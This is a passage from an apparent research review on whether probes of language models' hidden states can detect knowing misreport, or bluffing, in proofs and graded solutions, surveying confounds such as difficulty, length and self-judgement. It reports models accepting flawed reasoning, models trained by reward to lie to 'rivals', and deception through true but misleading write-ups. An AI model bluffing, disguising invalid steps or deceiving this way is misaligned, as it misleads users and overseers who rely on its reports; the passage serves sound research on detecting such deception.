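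The result for shuffled steps meets one requirement for saying that a model knowingly misreported, because the information was present in cases where the model gave the wrong verdict. But that information may only be about word order. A solution that opens with a total and ends with its parts looks unusual on the page, and the researchers gave no text baseline. A model could register the unusual order without treating it as a fault. GPT-5.4 did something similar in writing when it called the order of one shuffled solution "not ideal" and gave it full marks.

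For missing premises, the probe was 2 points worse than GPT-oss-20B's verdicts and about 5 points better than the two Qwen models' verdicts. This gives little reason to think the models detected many invented premises and then ignored them. If the same is true of premise smuggling in proofs, it would happen more often because models fail to notice the premise than because they knowingly misreport it. This inference is tentative because the probe read only one token and could find only information that a weighted sum can extract.

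The researchers also tracked the signal while the models reasoned about a solution, training a separate probe at each of ten points, again using only cases in which the verdict was right. For flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B accepted, the predicted probability of validity started at about 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the correct answer gradually overrides the model's representation of the reasoning. But the probability would rise in the same way if the probe were detecting the model's coming verdict as it formed. Because the probability starts near 0.5 rather than near 0, the result also doesn't show that the model detected a fault at the start.

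### What happens when the answer changes

To test whether the correct answer caused the wrong verdicts, Sun and colleagues used causal patching. They took flawed solutions that the model had accepted and made copies with 1 added to the final answer. Then they ran the model on the original solution but replaced its hidden states at the answer with those from the copy. For comparison, they also changed the answer in the text itself. The table shows how often the verdict changed from correct to incorrect:

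| Model | Answer changed in the text | Hidden states replaced at all layers | Hidden states replaced at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% (layer 16) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% (layer 15) |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% (layer 19) |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% (layer 72) |

The single layer was the one where the probe had been most accurate. Flip rates were similar across the four kinds of flaw, at 40% to 67%.

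These results show that the answer strongly influences the verdict, but they don't show that the model notices the flawed reasoning once the correct answer is gone. The patched solution has a wrong answer, which is a good reason to reject it. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B first accepted a circular solution to an algebra problem. After patching, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, without mentioning the circular reasoning. The researchers nevertheless classed this as correctly identifying and penalising the flaw. In another example, the model still accepted the solution and called its answer correct.

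A useful control would be to patch wrong answers into sound solutions. If the verdict flipped equally often in those solutions, the flaw in the reasoning would have had no effect. The experiment also doesn't show whether the signal the probe reads can influence the verdict, because the researchers replaced the entire hidden states at the answer, not just that signal.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) describes a possible mechanism in four smaller models of about 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. It identifies "consistency heads", parts of the model that respond to whether the digits of a calculated result match those of the final answer. This check misses an error if the same wrong number appears in both places. Patching a few of these heads made the models much better at detecting such errors. The task was basic arithmetic, but comparing a step with the expected conclusion would be an equally poor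 way to check a proof.

### When the wrong answer is the model's own

In VAIR, the model grades someone else's work. Subhnil and colleagues instead studied a model's own failed attempts. They ran the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, and each made about 144,000 attempts at 35,854 hard mathematics problems with checkable answers.

To tell whether a failed attempt had ever been recoverable, the researchers divided it into steps of at least 400 tokens and sampled continuations after selected steps. With K continuations after step *t*, the estimated chance of success is

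p̂ₜ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_K)/K,

where each Y is 1 if that continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. Because a chance of success can fall and then recover, they also take the highest value from that point onwards:

V*ₜ = the largest p̂ₛ for any *s* ≥ *t*.

In an invented example, the model continues an attempt eight times from each of steps 0 to 5 and succeeds 6, 4, 0, 2, 0 and 0 times. Its estimated chances of success are therefore 0.75, 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0. The zero at step 2 isn't final, because the chance rises again at step 3. V* is 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the attempt becomes unrecoverable at step 4.

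Subhnil and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.1 to sort wrong attempts into three types:

- Capability gap: V* is at or below 0.1 from step 0, so the model almost never solves the problem.
- Derailment (a "PIT" in the paper): V* starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or lower at some later step.
- Near miss: V* stays above 0.1 to the end, so the model could still have reached the right answer.

The researchers then trained a probe to predict whether an attempt's final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A text baseline scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model using only eleven features of the writing, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The researchers had decided in advance that the probe had to beat the baseline by at least 0.05 to count as evidence that it used information in the hidden states, and it beat the baseline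 by about 0.035. Adding the probe's score to the text baseline raised the baseline's AUROC by between 0.034 and 0.041, so the hidden states contributed some information beyond the eleven features.

The probe rated most wrong answers as more likely right than wrong. This is the share of wrong attempts to which it gave a probability of at least 0.5:

| Type of failure | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
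| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Derailment | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The probe missed more than three-quarters of the 8B model's wrong answers. Part of the reason is that only about 17% of that model's attempts were wrong, so a calibrated probe needs strong evidence before it scores an answer below 0.5. It still tended to score wrong answers lower than right ones (AUROC 0.81). For most wrong answers, then, the hidden states gave reason for less confidence than usual, but not enough to conclude that the answer was wrong. Subhnil and colleagues didn't measure how confidently the models stated these answers, so we can't tell from these numbers how often the models were bluffing.

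Other features of the attempts partly explain why models appear more confident in derailments than in near misses. After the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success, the gap in miss rates shrank from about 35 points to 12.5 for the 8B model and from about 22 points to 3.7 for the 4B model.

A probe with a different design reversed the order. For the 8B model, the original probe scored a random derailment higher than a random near miss 76% of the time. The second probe, which read hidden states from the same layers, did so only 40% of the time. It was trained on the continuation results for wrong attempts, and near misses by definition still have some chance of success at the end. The two probes also differed in structure and training schedule, so the training labels may not explain the whole reversal. Either way, the order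 depends at least as much on how the probe was built as on what the model registered.

### Finding the step that failed

To detect a bluff in a proof, a signal has to identify the faulty step, not just show that the attempt failed. Subhnil and colleagues tested for such a signal by training probes to find the step at which a derailed attempt became unrecoverable.

They compared these probes with a rule that uses only the length of the attempt. For an attempt with L steps, the rule picks the whole number nearest to *f*(L − 1), where *f* is a fixed fraction chosen on other problems. With *f* = 0.75, it picks step 15 in every 21-step attempt. The rule works fairly well because derailments tend to come late.

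On 2,289 derailed attempts by the 4B model, the best version of the probe landed within two steps of the correct step 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule. None of ten training runs beat the rule. Averaging five probes beat it by 2.6 points, but only with one of two training settings. For the 8B model, the only probe tested scored 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

The probe that predicted correctness gave only a slightly lower probability at the failing step, where the attempt became unrecoverable. For the 8B model, the probability was 0.035 lower there than at the attempt's other steps, but only 0.005 lower than at steps in a similar position. For the 4B model, the second difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The probe's output may have changed so little because the chance of success was usually already low just before the failing step, so the drop there was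 often small.

These results don't prove that the information is absent. Because of a processing error, the probes read each step too early, and for about half of the attempts the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy, since they rest on 4 to 16 continuations at about every second step. When the researchers labelled 815 of the attempts twice with different numbers of continuations, the failure type changed for 84. The resolution is also coarse, because a prediction within two steps can fall anywhere in a stretch of at least 2,000 tokens, which could hold an entire proof.

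### Unrecoverable is not the same as invalid

A better probe for these labels still wouldn't measure whether a step is valid. For example, the invalid step in the odd-number proof wouldn't lower the chance of a right answer, so the labels wouldn't mark it as a failure.

Conversely, a valid step can reduce the chance of success to zero, as when a model correctly rewrites an equation in a form it can't solve. Subhnil and colleagues note that their method counts a continuation as successful even if it reaches the right answer by an invalid argument. They also cut off each continuation at 4,096 tokens, so a sound approach that needs more tokens can look like one that fails.

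Proofs are also harder to label. A short answer is easy to check, but deciding whether a continued proof succeeds requires grading the whole proof. If an automatic grader is biased toward familiar conclusions, as the models in VAIR seem to be, the labels will contain its errors.

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, show that the two properties can differ in practice. Ni and colleagues describe these scores as estimates of how likely the reasoning is to lead to a correct solution, which is recoverability. Sun and colleagues tested three such models and one that scores whole solutions. The four models caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flawed solutions in VAIR, and only 18% to 49% of those with missing reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model caught 93.8% of flawed solutions when the answer was also wrong.

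### Other attempts to locate errors

Arithmetic gives a clearer signal. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained simple probes on three-digit additions. From the model's hidden states, the probes could recover both the model's answer and the correct one, even when the two differed. Error detectors built on this idea were over 90% accurate, and the probes also worked well on the additions in written solutions to GSM8K problems. These results may not carry over to proofs, because a proof step may depend on a theorem whose conditions the model never checked, whereas an addition has a single answer that the model can compute directly.

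Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, looked for the first error in longer solutions. They treat the hidden states of successive steps as a path, and expect the path to make an unusual jump at the first mistake. In its simplest form, their score for a step is

S(t) = the average of ‖φₜ − Y‖² over correct steps,

where φₜ records the step's position, its change from the previous step and the change in that change, and Y is the same record for a correct step. They call this a transport cost because it measures how far one would have to move the step to match the correct ones.

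One of the two detectors, the "teacher", reached an AUROC of 0.91 on ProcessBench, but it needs labels showing which steps are correct before it can score them. It subtracts the average hidden state of a solution's correct steps, and this alone can make correct steps look closer together. If four of five random vectors are labelled correct, the average squared distance from the mean of those four is 0.75 units for each of the four and 1.25 for the fifth, although only the label distinguishes the fifth. The teacher's score is therefore poor evidence that the hidden states mark the error.

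The "student" doesn't need labels when it is used. Its AUROC on ProcessBench was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary probe. But it found the exact first error, or correctly reported that there was none, only 34.4% of the time. A baseline that used only the model's uncertainty about each next token did so 46.3% of the time. When Alvarez and Baheri trained the student on one model's hidden states and tested it on another's, its AUROC fell to between 0.33 and 0.59.

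The student did much better on PRM800K, another set of labelled mathematics solutions, with an AUROC of 0.998 and the right location 92.9% of the time. When the researchers left PRM800K out of the training data, these figures dropped to 0.51 and 9.7%, so the near-perfect score evidently depended on something particular to that dataset. Twelve models wrote the solutions in ProcessBench, so the hidden states probably come mostly from models reading other models' work. They would then reflect a model's internal state when it reads an error rather than when it writes one.

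Alvarez and Baheri prove that their method can find the first error if that error causes a large enough jump. They also point out that no detector of this kind can be sure to find a mistake if the model's hidden states look just like those for correct reasoning. To study bluffing, researchers need to establish whether such a jump occurs.

### The missing test on proofs

A search of recent preprints found no study that tests probes on human-graded steps from models' own natural-language proofs. Ni and colleagues come closest, but language models supplied nearly all their labels. The Open Proof Corpus has human verdicts on thousands of model-written proofs, but each verdict covers a whole proof.

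Work on locating errors in proofs has so far relied on the text. Wang and colleagues ask a system either to accept a proof or to name its first erroneous step, and they use formal tools to look for evidence. They score the verdict and the location separately. Probes need separate scores too, because a probe could classify most proofs correctly by detecting difficulty, without ever locating the faulty step.

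Some errors may leave no signal in a model's hidden states for a probe to detect. Sun examined the flawed research-level proofs that a model accepted when it read each one as a whole, and found that they contained false mathematical claims that looked rigorous and plausible, on topics unfamiliar to the model. A model that lacks the knowledge to dispute such a claim when reading it is unlikely to have registered the error when writing it. To test this, experts would need to mark the first invalid step in proofs written by an open model. Researchers would then compare the model's hidden states at those steps with its states at equally difficult valid steps that it asserted with the same confidence.

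## Could the probe be reading something other than correctness?

A probe trained on correctness labels will use anything in the hidden states that helps predict them. Wrong answers are more common on hard problems, in long solutions and after hedging, so a probe can score well by detecting difficulty, length or hedging. Researchers can test for each of these, and the apparent signal often shrinks when they do. In one study of a small model on logic puzzles, some signal survived a control for difficulty, but a program that read only the text predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. None of the studies below tested steps in natural-language proofs, so they mainly show which explanations a study of proofs would have to rule out.

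### Hard problems

If a model fails most hard problems, a probe that detects difficulty can predict failure even when the model has no internal signal of an error. Researchers can test for this by checking whether simple facts about the problem predict correctness as well as the hidden states do.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran this test on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter "looped" model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Each question listed a few facts and rules, such as "if the engine starts, then it is raining", and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

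In earlier versions of the study, the probe read everything before the final-answer line. Kirin then found that 56% of 1,557 answers already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of each answer and left out answers that had already stated a conclusion.

On these answers the probe had an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, meaning the probabilities the model had assigned to the tokens it wrote, scored only 0.515. But two facts about the question, the length of the prompt and the number of rules needed, scored 0.686 on their own. Kirin therefore repeated the test on 1,164 new questions, with six facts about the question in the baseline:

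| Predictor | AUROC on the new questions |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and six facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

The hidden states added 0.053 to the stronger baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random divisions of the questions for cross-validation, so the result depended on the division used. The baseline is demanding because one of its six facts is which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new question.

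*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also included difficulty in its baseline by sorting questions into categories the models found easier or harder. Hidden states then improved the prediction of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points. Within one category they improved it by 3.0 points, and within another they worsened it by 2.5, but both changes were within the noise.

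### Two answers to the same question

A better way to control for difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. A probe scores every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0. There are 100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The probe ranks 81 of these pairs correctly, ties on 18 and ranks one incorrectly, so its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. But the 18 ties are the pairs in which both answers are to the same question, so its AUROC on those pairs is 0.5, which is chance level.

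This design also controls for unmeasured features of a question, which a list of six facts can't do. On the second set of questions, Kirin's probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. So the probe was detecting something besides difficulty.

Kirin found that in 78% of the 237 available pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. It may therefore have been detecting that the model was about to answer too early, which is a useful warning sign but isn't the same as registering an error. Kirin made this check after seeing the main result, so it needs repeating on new data. The signal may also be specific to this model and task. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a related model, neither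 distinguishable from chance.

Kirin trained another probe to predict which of the three options an answer would end with. On 155 wrong answers, it picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's own option only 17%. In the same comparison as before, where two answers to one question ended in different options, the probe followed each answer's own option just 54% of the time, about chance. It was apparently responding to something both attempts shared, such as the question itself, and not to what happened in either attempt. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model knew the right option while it was writing the wrong one.

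For proofs, the equivalent comparison is between a valid and an invalid version of the same step. Comparing two whole proofs of one theorem would control for the theorem's difficulty, but not for the difficulty of individual steps, which can vary widely within a proof.

### Length, format and hedging

Small decisions about the data can let length affect a probe's score. In an early test on GSM8K, Kirin cut the text just before the correct number first appeared, so that the probe couldn't see it. The cutoff therefore depended on whether the solution contained that number, which is closely related to the label. The labels were also flawed. On 600 other problems, the same procedure would have marked 747 of 2,400 answers as wrong when they were right, largely because it stopped the model after 224 tokens. A probe trained on such labels could score well by predicting which solutions run long.

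Cutting every text to 48 tokens removes the differences in length that the probe could use instead of correctness. Length also matters for locating errors. Subhnil and colleagues found that a rule based only on length did about as well as their probes, or better.

Hedging is a particular concern for studies of bluffing. If models often write "perhaps" or "wait" near their mistakes, a probe can score well by detecting those words. But it would then miss bluffed steps, which contain no stated doubt. Researchers can check for this by measuring the probe's AUROC only on steps that the model asserts without hedging, or by comparing the probe with a text-only baseline trained on the same passages.

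The text baseline has to be a strong one. Kirin trained two language models to predict correctness from the question and the first 48 tokens of the answer:

| Predictor | First set, all questions | Second set, all questions | Second set, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| DeBERTa, reading text | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reading text | 0.552 | 0.651 | 0.616 |

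The hidden states seem to hold much more information than the text if Qwen is the only comparison, but not once DeBERTa is included. However, DeBERTa's result on the first set depends heavily on how the answers are labelled. When Kirin labelled each answer by its first stated conclusion instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe rose to 0.777. The second set used these better labels from the start, and even a simple classifier based on word and character frequencies ranked 75% of its same-question pairs correctly.

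If the probe only matches the text baseline, the result doesn't support the claim that the model hides its errors, though the model may still have an internal signal.

A probe's apparent advantage over other predictors may also be statistical noise. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used hidden states to predict whether a model was sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. Its probe beat a word-frequency baseline by 0.11, but it beat a predictor trained on the model's output uncertainty by only 0.033, with an interval that includes zero (−0.074 to 0.141). A probe trained to predict correctness scored 0.766 on shortcut sensitivity, about as well as the probe trained for that purpose. The paper recommends comparing probes by default with a trained baseline on the same items, not just with random directions or surface features.

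### Familiar material

Models may produce errors based on learned associations through much the same internal process as correct facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by separating two kinds of factual error. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates the two names. If the sentence is about Brenda Johnston, on whom the model has no information, it may guess "Portland".

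The researchers sorted errors by blocking attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, from the person's name to the later tokens. If this changed the model's predictions by more than the average change for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the name. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated. They then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers:

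| What the detector uses | Llama: associated / unassociated errors | Mistral: associated / unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.63 / 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 / 0.86 | 0.46 / 0.89 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. Training a model to decline questions had a similar limit. A Llama model trained on questions that produced unassociated errors declined 82% of new questions of that type, while one trained on questions that produced associated errors declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

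Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated errors, so a single probe with the two AUROCs in the table would score about 0.89 on all errors in their natural proportions, which would hide this weakness.

The result partly follows from the sorting method, which selects errors that depend on the name about as much as correct answers do. But 0.69 is above chance, so the hidden states contained some information about truth, even for familiar errors. The study covers only one-phrase factual completions by models that don't write out their reasoning.

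If the same thing happens in proofs, a probe will be weakest on familiar-sounding mistakes. For example, a model might write "the sequence is bounded, so it converges". This step is invalid, because the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, … is bounded but doesn't converge. It sounds familiar because textbooks often mention boundedness and convergence together, and because it resembles the theorem that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. This would be a form of premise smuggling in which the model recalls the wrong claim as readily as the right one.

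Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) partly answer this question in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. They found that probes draw on more than one source of information. They studied 12 models, including two Qwen3 reasoning models, on four sets of factual questions. When they blocked attention from the key words of the question, the probe's prediction changed sharply for some answers, which they call question-anchored, and barely changed for others, which they call answer-anchored.

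Two further tests supported the division. Swapping in key words from a different question changed the probe's prediction more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. Running the model on the answer alone had little effect on answer-anchored predictions. Question-anchored answers were also more accurate and tended to concern better-known subjects, which suggests that the signal comes from the answer when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

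So hidden states may carry information about truth even when the model isn't recalling a fact. But the answer-anchored signal needs cautious interpretation. "Columbia" is correct for the capital of South Carolina and wrong for North Carolina, so a probe that ignores the question can't tell from that word alone whether the answer is correct. A longer answer may contain claims that the model can assess without the question, but the probe may also be responding to how typical or fluent the answer is. Luo and colleagues didn't separate familiar errors from guesses in these tests, so their results don't overturn those of Cheang and colleagues.

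Their method would be useful for testing probes on proofs. If blocking attention to a step's premises doesn't change the probe's score, the probe is not detecting whether the step follows from them.

### What the model will say

A probe may also predict the model's judgement of an answer, whether or not that judgement is right. The probes on flawed solutions with correct answers described in the previous section often behaved this way. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this explanation directly on four models of up to 14 billion parameters, all run without long reasoning.

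Lu took one right and one wrong answer to each question, on mathematics or film actors, and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed each answer was correct. The hidden states came from the end of the answer, before Lu asked for the verdict. The important cases are the ones where the model's verdict was confident but mistaken. There, a probe that reads correctness should score right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed, while a probe that reads the verdict should do the reverse.

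Even a probe trained only on correctness labels followed the model's verdict when the two conflicted. Lu trained the probe on one subject and tested it on the other, and in all eight comparisons it tended to score the wrong answers the model endorsed above the right ones (AUROC 0.57 to 0.87 for ranking wrong above right). Each question supplied one right and one wrong answer, so difficulty can't explain this. Lu selected the conflicts, so the result doesn't show how often they occur, and the probes tested were simple differences between averages. There was also an exception within a single subject. For Llama on mathematics, Lu could separate a direction that ranked answers by correctness from one that ranked them by the verdict.

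A probe that reads the model's verdicts would not flag a wrong, bluffed step that the model would endorse if asked. Such a probe could still help identify knowing misreport, since a low score on an asserted step would suggest that the model would reject the step if asked.

### When two labels are identical

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains how a similar confusion can arise from the training data alone. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite:

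| Listener | "What is true" | "What I will say" |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are identical, so they can't tell from that data which one the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the labels are exact opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1, and a probe that scores 0.006 for truth scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

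Jayabahu used rewards to train versions of Gemma-2-9B until they lied to rivals every time. Their final-layer hidden states still contained information about the truth, since a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on them. A probe trained on allies alone averaged 0.006 for truth on the same states, which someone might misread as a sign that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

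The mixed training set was about twice as large, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement. Aliasing also doesn't determine which of the aliased labels a probe will track. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, and their ally-trained probes still detected the truth fairly well, scoring 0.815 and 0.969.

Ordinary validation can't detect that a probe is reading something other than correctness. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and tested two probes on one of the wordings. One probe had been trained on that wording and the other on a reference wording, both using only conversations with allies. Both were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. In conversations with rivals, the AUROC for truth was 0.080 for the probe trained on the tested wording and 0.986 for the probe trained on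 the reference wording.

Proof data would have the same flaw if the model asserted every valid step in the training set and withdrew every invalid one, because the labels "valid" and "will be asserted" would then match on every step. To separate them, researchers need valid steps that the model doubted and invalid steps that it asserted, so experts must already have found some bluffs.

### How the question is worded

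Rewording a question can make a probe perform worse even when the model's judgment stays the same. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* tested this by asking models about the same answers in different ways. Changing the reply from "Yes/No" to "A/B" barely affected the probe. But changing the question from "Is the proposed answer correct?" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" lowered its AUROC from 0.815 to 0.650. Reversing the meanings of "Yes" and "No" caused a similar drop.

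To repair the probe, the researchers compared hidden states for the same answer under different instructions and found the few directions in which they differed most. This step needs no labels for correctness. If *w* is the probe's list of weights and the columns of E are these directions, the repaired probe uses

(I − EEᵀ)*w*,

which removes the part of *w* that lies along them. On the negated question, its AUROC rose to 0.802, almost equal to the 0.805 of a probe trained on that question. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, negation had reduced the original probe to 0.504, and the repair brought it back to 0.827. So a score at chance doesn't prove that a model has no judgment to read.

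Negation lowered the original probe's score mainly in late layers. Halfway through the models, the probe scored about 0.78 on both the ordinary and the negated question. This is a reason to test middle layers on proofs, where a model may write "it does not follow that" or assume a claim in order to refute it.

Asking for a judgment also strengthened the signal. A probe scored 0.741 at the end of the answer, before the question was asked, and 0.812 after it. The lower score is more relevant to proof writing. The study covers only yes-or-no judgments with very short replies.

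### Could the probe be doing the work?

A probe might also compute the answer from information that the model has stored but never combined. Using a simple probe reduces this risk, and comparing layers can test for it.

In one version of Jayabahu's game, the model had to work out the secret number. For example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the number is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The rule and the sizes varied, so a weighted sum of "which queue is larger" and "which way the rule runs" couldn't give the answer. A probe on Gemma was at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. If the probe could work out the answer from the prompt's wording, it should have succeeded in the early layers too. When the prompt stated the number, a probe could read it by layer 4, perhaps just by finding a copy of the prompt.

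Another check is to train a probe on randomly shuffled labels. In a separate task, Kirin's probes picked the best of several candidate answers, where chance was 28%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 33% and 42%, for reasons Kirin couldn't identify. One probe trained on the real labels scored 40%, which was 12 points above chance but only 6 points above its own shuffled control.

### Controls for a claim about proof steps

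A study claiming that a probe reads the validity of steps in a model's own proofs would need at least these controls:

1. Experts label each step for validity. The data include invalid steps with true conclusions and valid steps with false ones. Proofs by contradiction supply the second kind, because a valid step from a false assumption can lead to a false statement.
2. All proofs of one theorem go into either the training set or the test set, so the probe can't succeed by remembering the theorem.
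3. The main test compares valid and invalid versions of the same step, matched for length, position and confidence of wording. With 100 independent pairs, a score of 60% would only just exclude chance.
4. A strong language model trained on the same text and labels provides the baseline, and the researchers report an interval for the difference between it and the probe.
5. The training data include asserted invalid steps and doubted valid ones. The researchers report the AUROC on asserted steps separately, and within those, on steps that the model would endorse if asked.
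6. The test set includes misused versions of well-known theorems and correct uses of obscure ones.
7. The probe's score falls when a change to an earlier premise makes an unchanged sentence invalid, and stays about the same after an equally large edit that doesn't affect validity.
8. The researchers fix the probe and its layer before the final test, and compare the result with shuffled labels and with early layers.

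## Does a readable signal mean the model knows?

If a probe detects a flaw in a proof step, the model's hidden states contain information about that flaw. But the model may not use that information or may be unable to report it, and then "knowing misreport" is the wrong description. Experiments on factual questions and short reasoning tasks partly support the case for knowing misreport, but none establishes it for steps in natural-language proofs.

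### The argument in five premises

Suppose a model writes in the middle of a proof, "*f* is continuous everywhere, so it is differentiable everywhere." The step is invalid, since |*x*| is continuous but has no derivative at 0. A probe gives the step a low score, yet the model asserts it without any doubt. To conclude that the model knowingly misreported the step, one needs five premises:

1. When the model asserts the step, its hidden states contain information that the step is invalid.
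2. This information amounts to a belief that the step is wrong or unproved, which is more than a slight drop in confidence.
3. The information can affect what the model writes.
4. The model could have reported the problem at that point.
5. The model asserts the step in spite of the belief, so the confident wording is not an accident.

Premise 1 is about whether information is present in the model, premise 3 is about whether the model uses it, and premise 4 is about whether the model could report it. Each needs its own test. A probe can show that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the model writes something different. To test whether the model could report it, they can ask the model to mark any step it can't justify, then check whether it marks the flawed step more often than valid steps of similar difficulty.

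A model could pass some of these tests and fail others. Its hidden states might encode that the proof never excluded functions with corners, without that information affecting whether the model later writes "so". It might also use such information to write longer justifications at doubtful steps, but still be unable to identify those steps when asked.

Premise 1 is uncertain for proofs. The closest results, from the ProofNet probes, rely on labels from language models, and no one has reported how well those probes perform on invalid steps that a model asserts without hedging. Even if a better probe settled Premise 1, the other premises would still need support.

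### What would count as a belief?

In decision theory, researchers infer a person's beliefs from choices, for example by offering a dollar if one event happens or a dollar if another does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this works badly for language models, which can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Since researchers can inspect and edit a model's internal states directly, they propose looking there for a representation that meets four conditions:

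- Accuracy: what the probe reads is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. For proofs, these would be elementary steps, such as "*a* and *b* are even, so *a* + *b* is even".
- Coherence: the readings agree across rewordings and logical combinations. A probe that accepts "it follows that *n* is even" should reject "it does not follow that *n* is even".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, such as number theory and topology.
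- Use: the model tends to rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

All four are matters of degree, and a probe can do well on one and badly on the rest. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two published methods for reading a model's beliefs and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. One had been over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negated sentences.

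They attribute the failure to the facts that researchers can use for training. These facts have to be uncontroversial, so truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Proof steps have the same problem, because most valid steps in a training set will also be common in textbooks. Uniformity looks doubtful too, because some correctness probes transferred badly between kinds of short-answer problems.

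The use condition is the hardest to test because how a model uses a belief depends on what else influences its output. An accurate belief that a step is invalid would help a candid model flag the step, but it would also help a deceptive model disguise it. So a model that doesn't state a doubt might still be using the signal, perhaps by making a citation vaguer or suddenly changing the topic.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) addresses a more modest question, whether a single underlying belief state would explain a model's different outputs. If it would, the model's stated confidence in a lemma should predict whether it relies on that lemma when something is at stake. The paper tests single decisions and leaves open whether the models have beliefs in any deeper sense. A long proof would be a harder test, because the same belief would have to show in many places.

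### When is a falsehood a knowing one?

Hollinsworth and colleagues needed a definition that they could apply to more than 160,000 transcripts. They treat a model as believing a statement if at least one of these is true:

- The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the result of a tool the model has run.
- The model denies the statement under some pressure, but affirms it after the smallest change to the context that removes the pressure.
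- The model does well on training data that it could not have learned without absorbing the statement.

The first criterion gives the clearest cases in proofs. If the reasoning chain ends with "I still can't prove this lemma" and the write-up calls the lemma "standard", the model has contradicted its own context. Readers can see this from the text without a probe, although a probe might help find similar cases where the chain contains no such admission.

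Suppose a model marks the lemma as unproved when the prompt accepts marked gaps, but not when the prompt demands a complete proof. By the second criterion, the model believed the lemma was unproved in both cases. But permission to mark gaps may lead the model to look for them, so it may have made that judgement only under the more lenient prompt.

The third criterion seems too broad for proofs. Any competent model has learned that continuous functions need not be differentiable, so it would meet the criterion whenever it wrote the faulty step, even when it didn't use that fact in its computation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires the model to know, in the context where it makes a statement, that the statement is false. By that standard, a model that has learned the relevant fact but fails to recall it doesn't know that its step is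 wrong.

Neither definition covers every misleading proof. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some open models can reliably deceive without stating anything false. A write-up that proves three easy cases in detail and omits the hard one may contain only true sentences and valid steps. A probe for false statements then has nothing to detect, but a hurried reader will think the theorem is proved.

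### Does the signal affect what the model writes?

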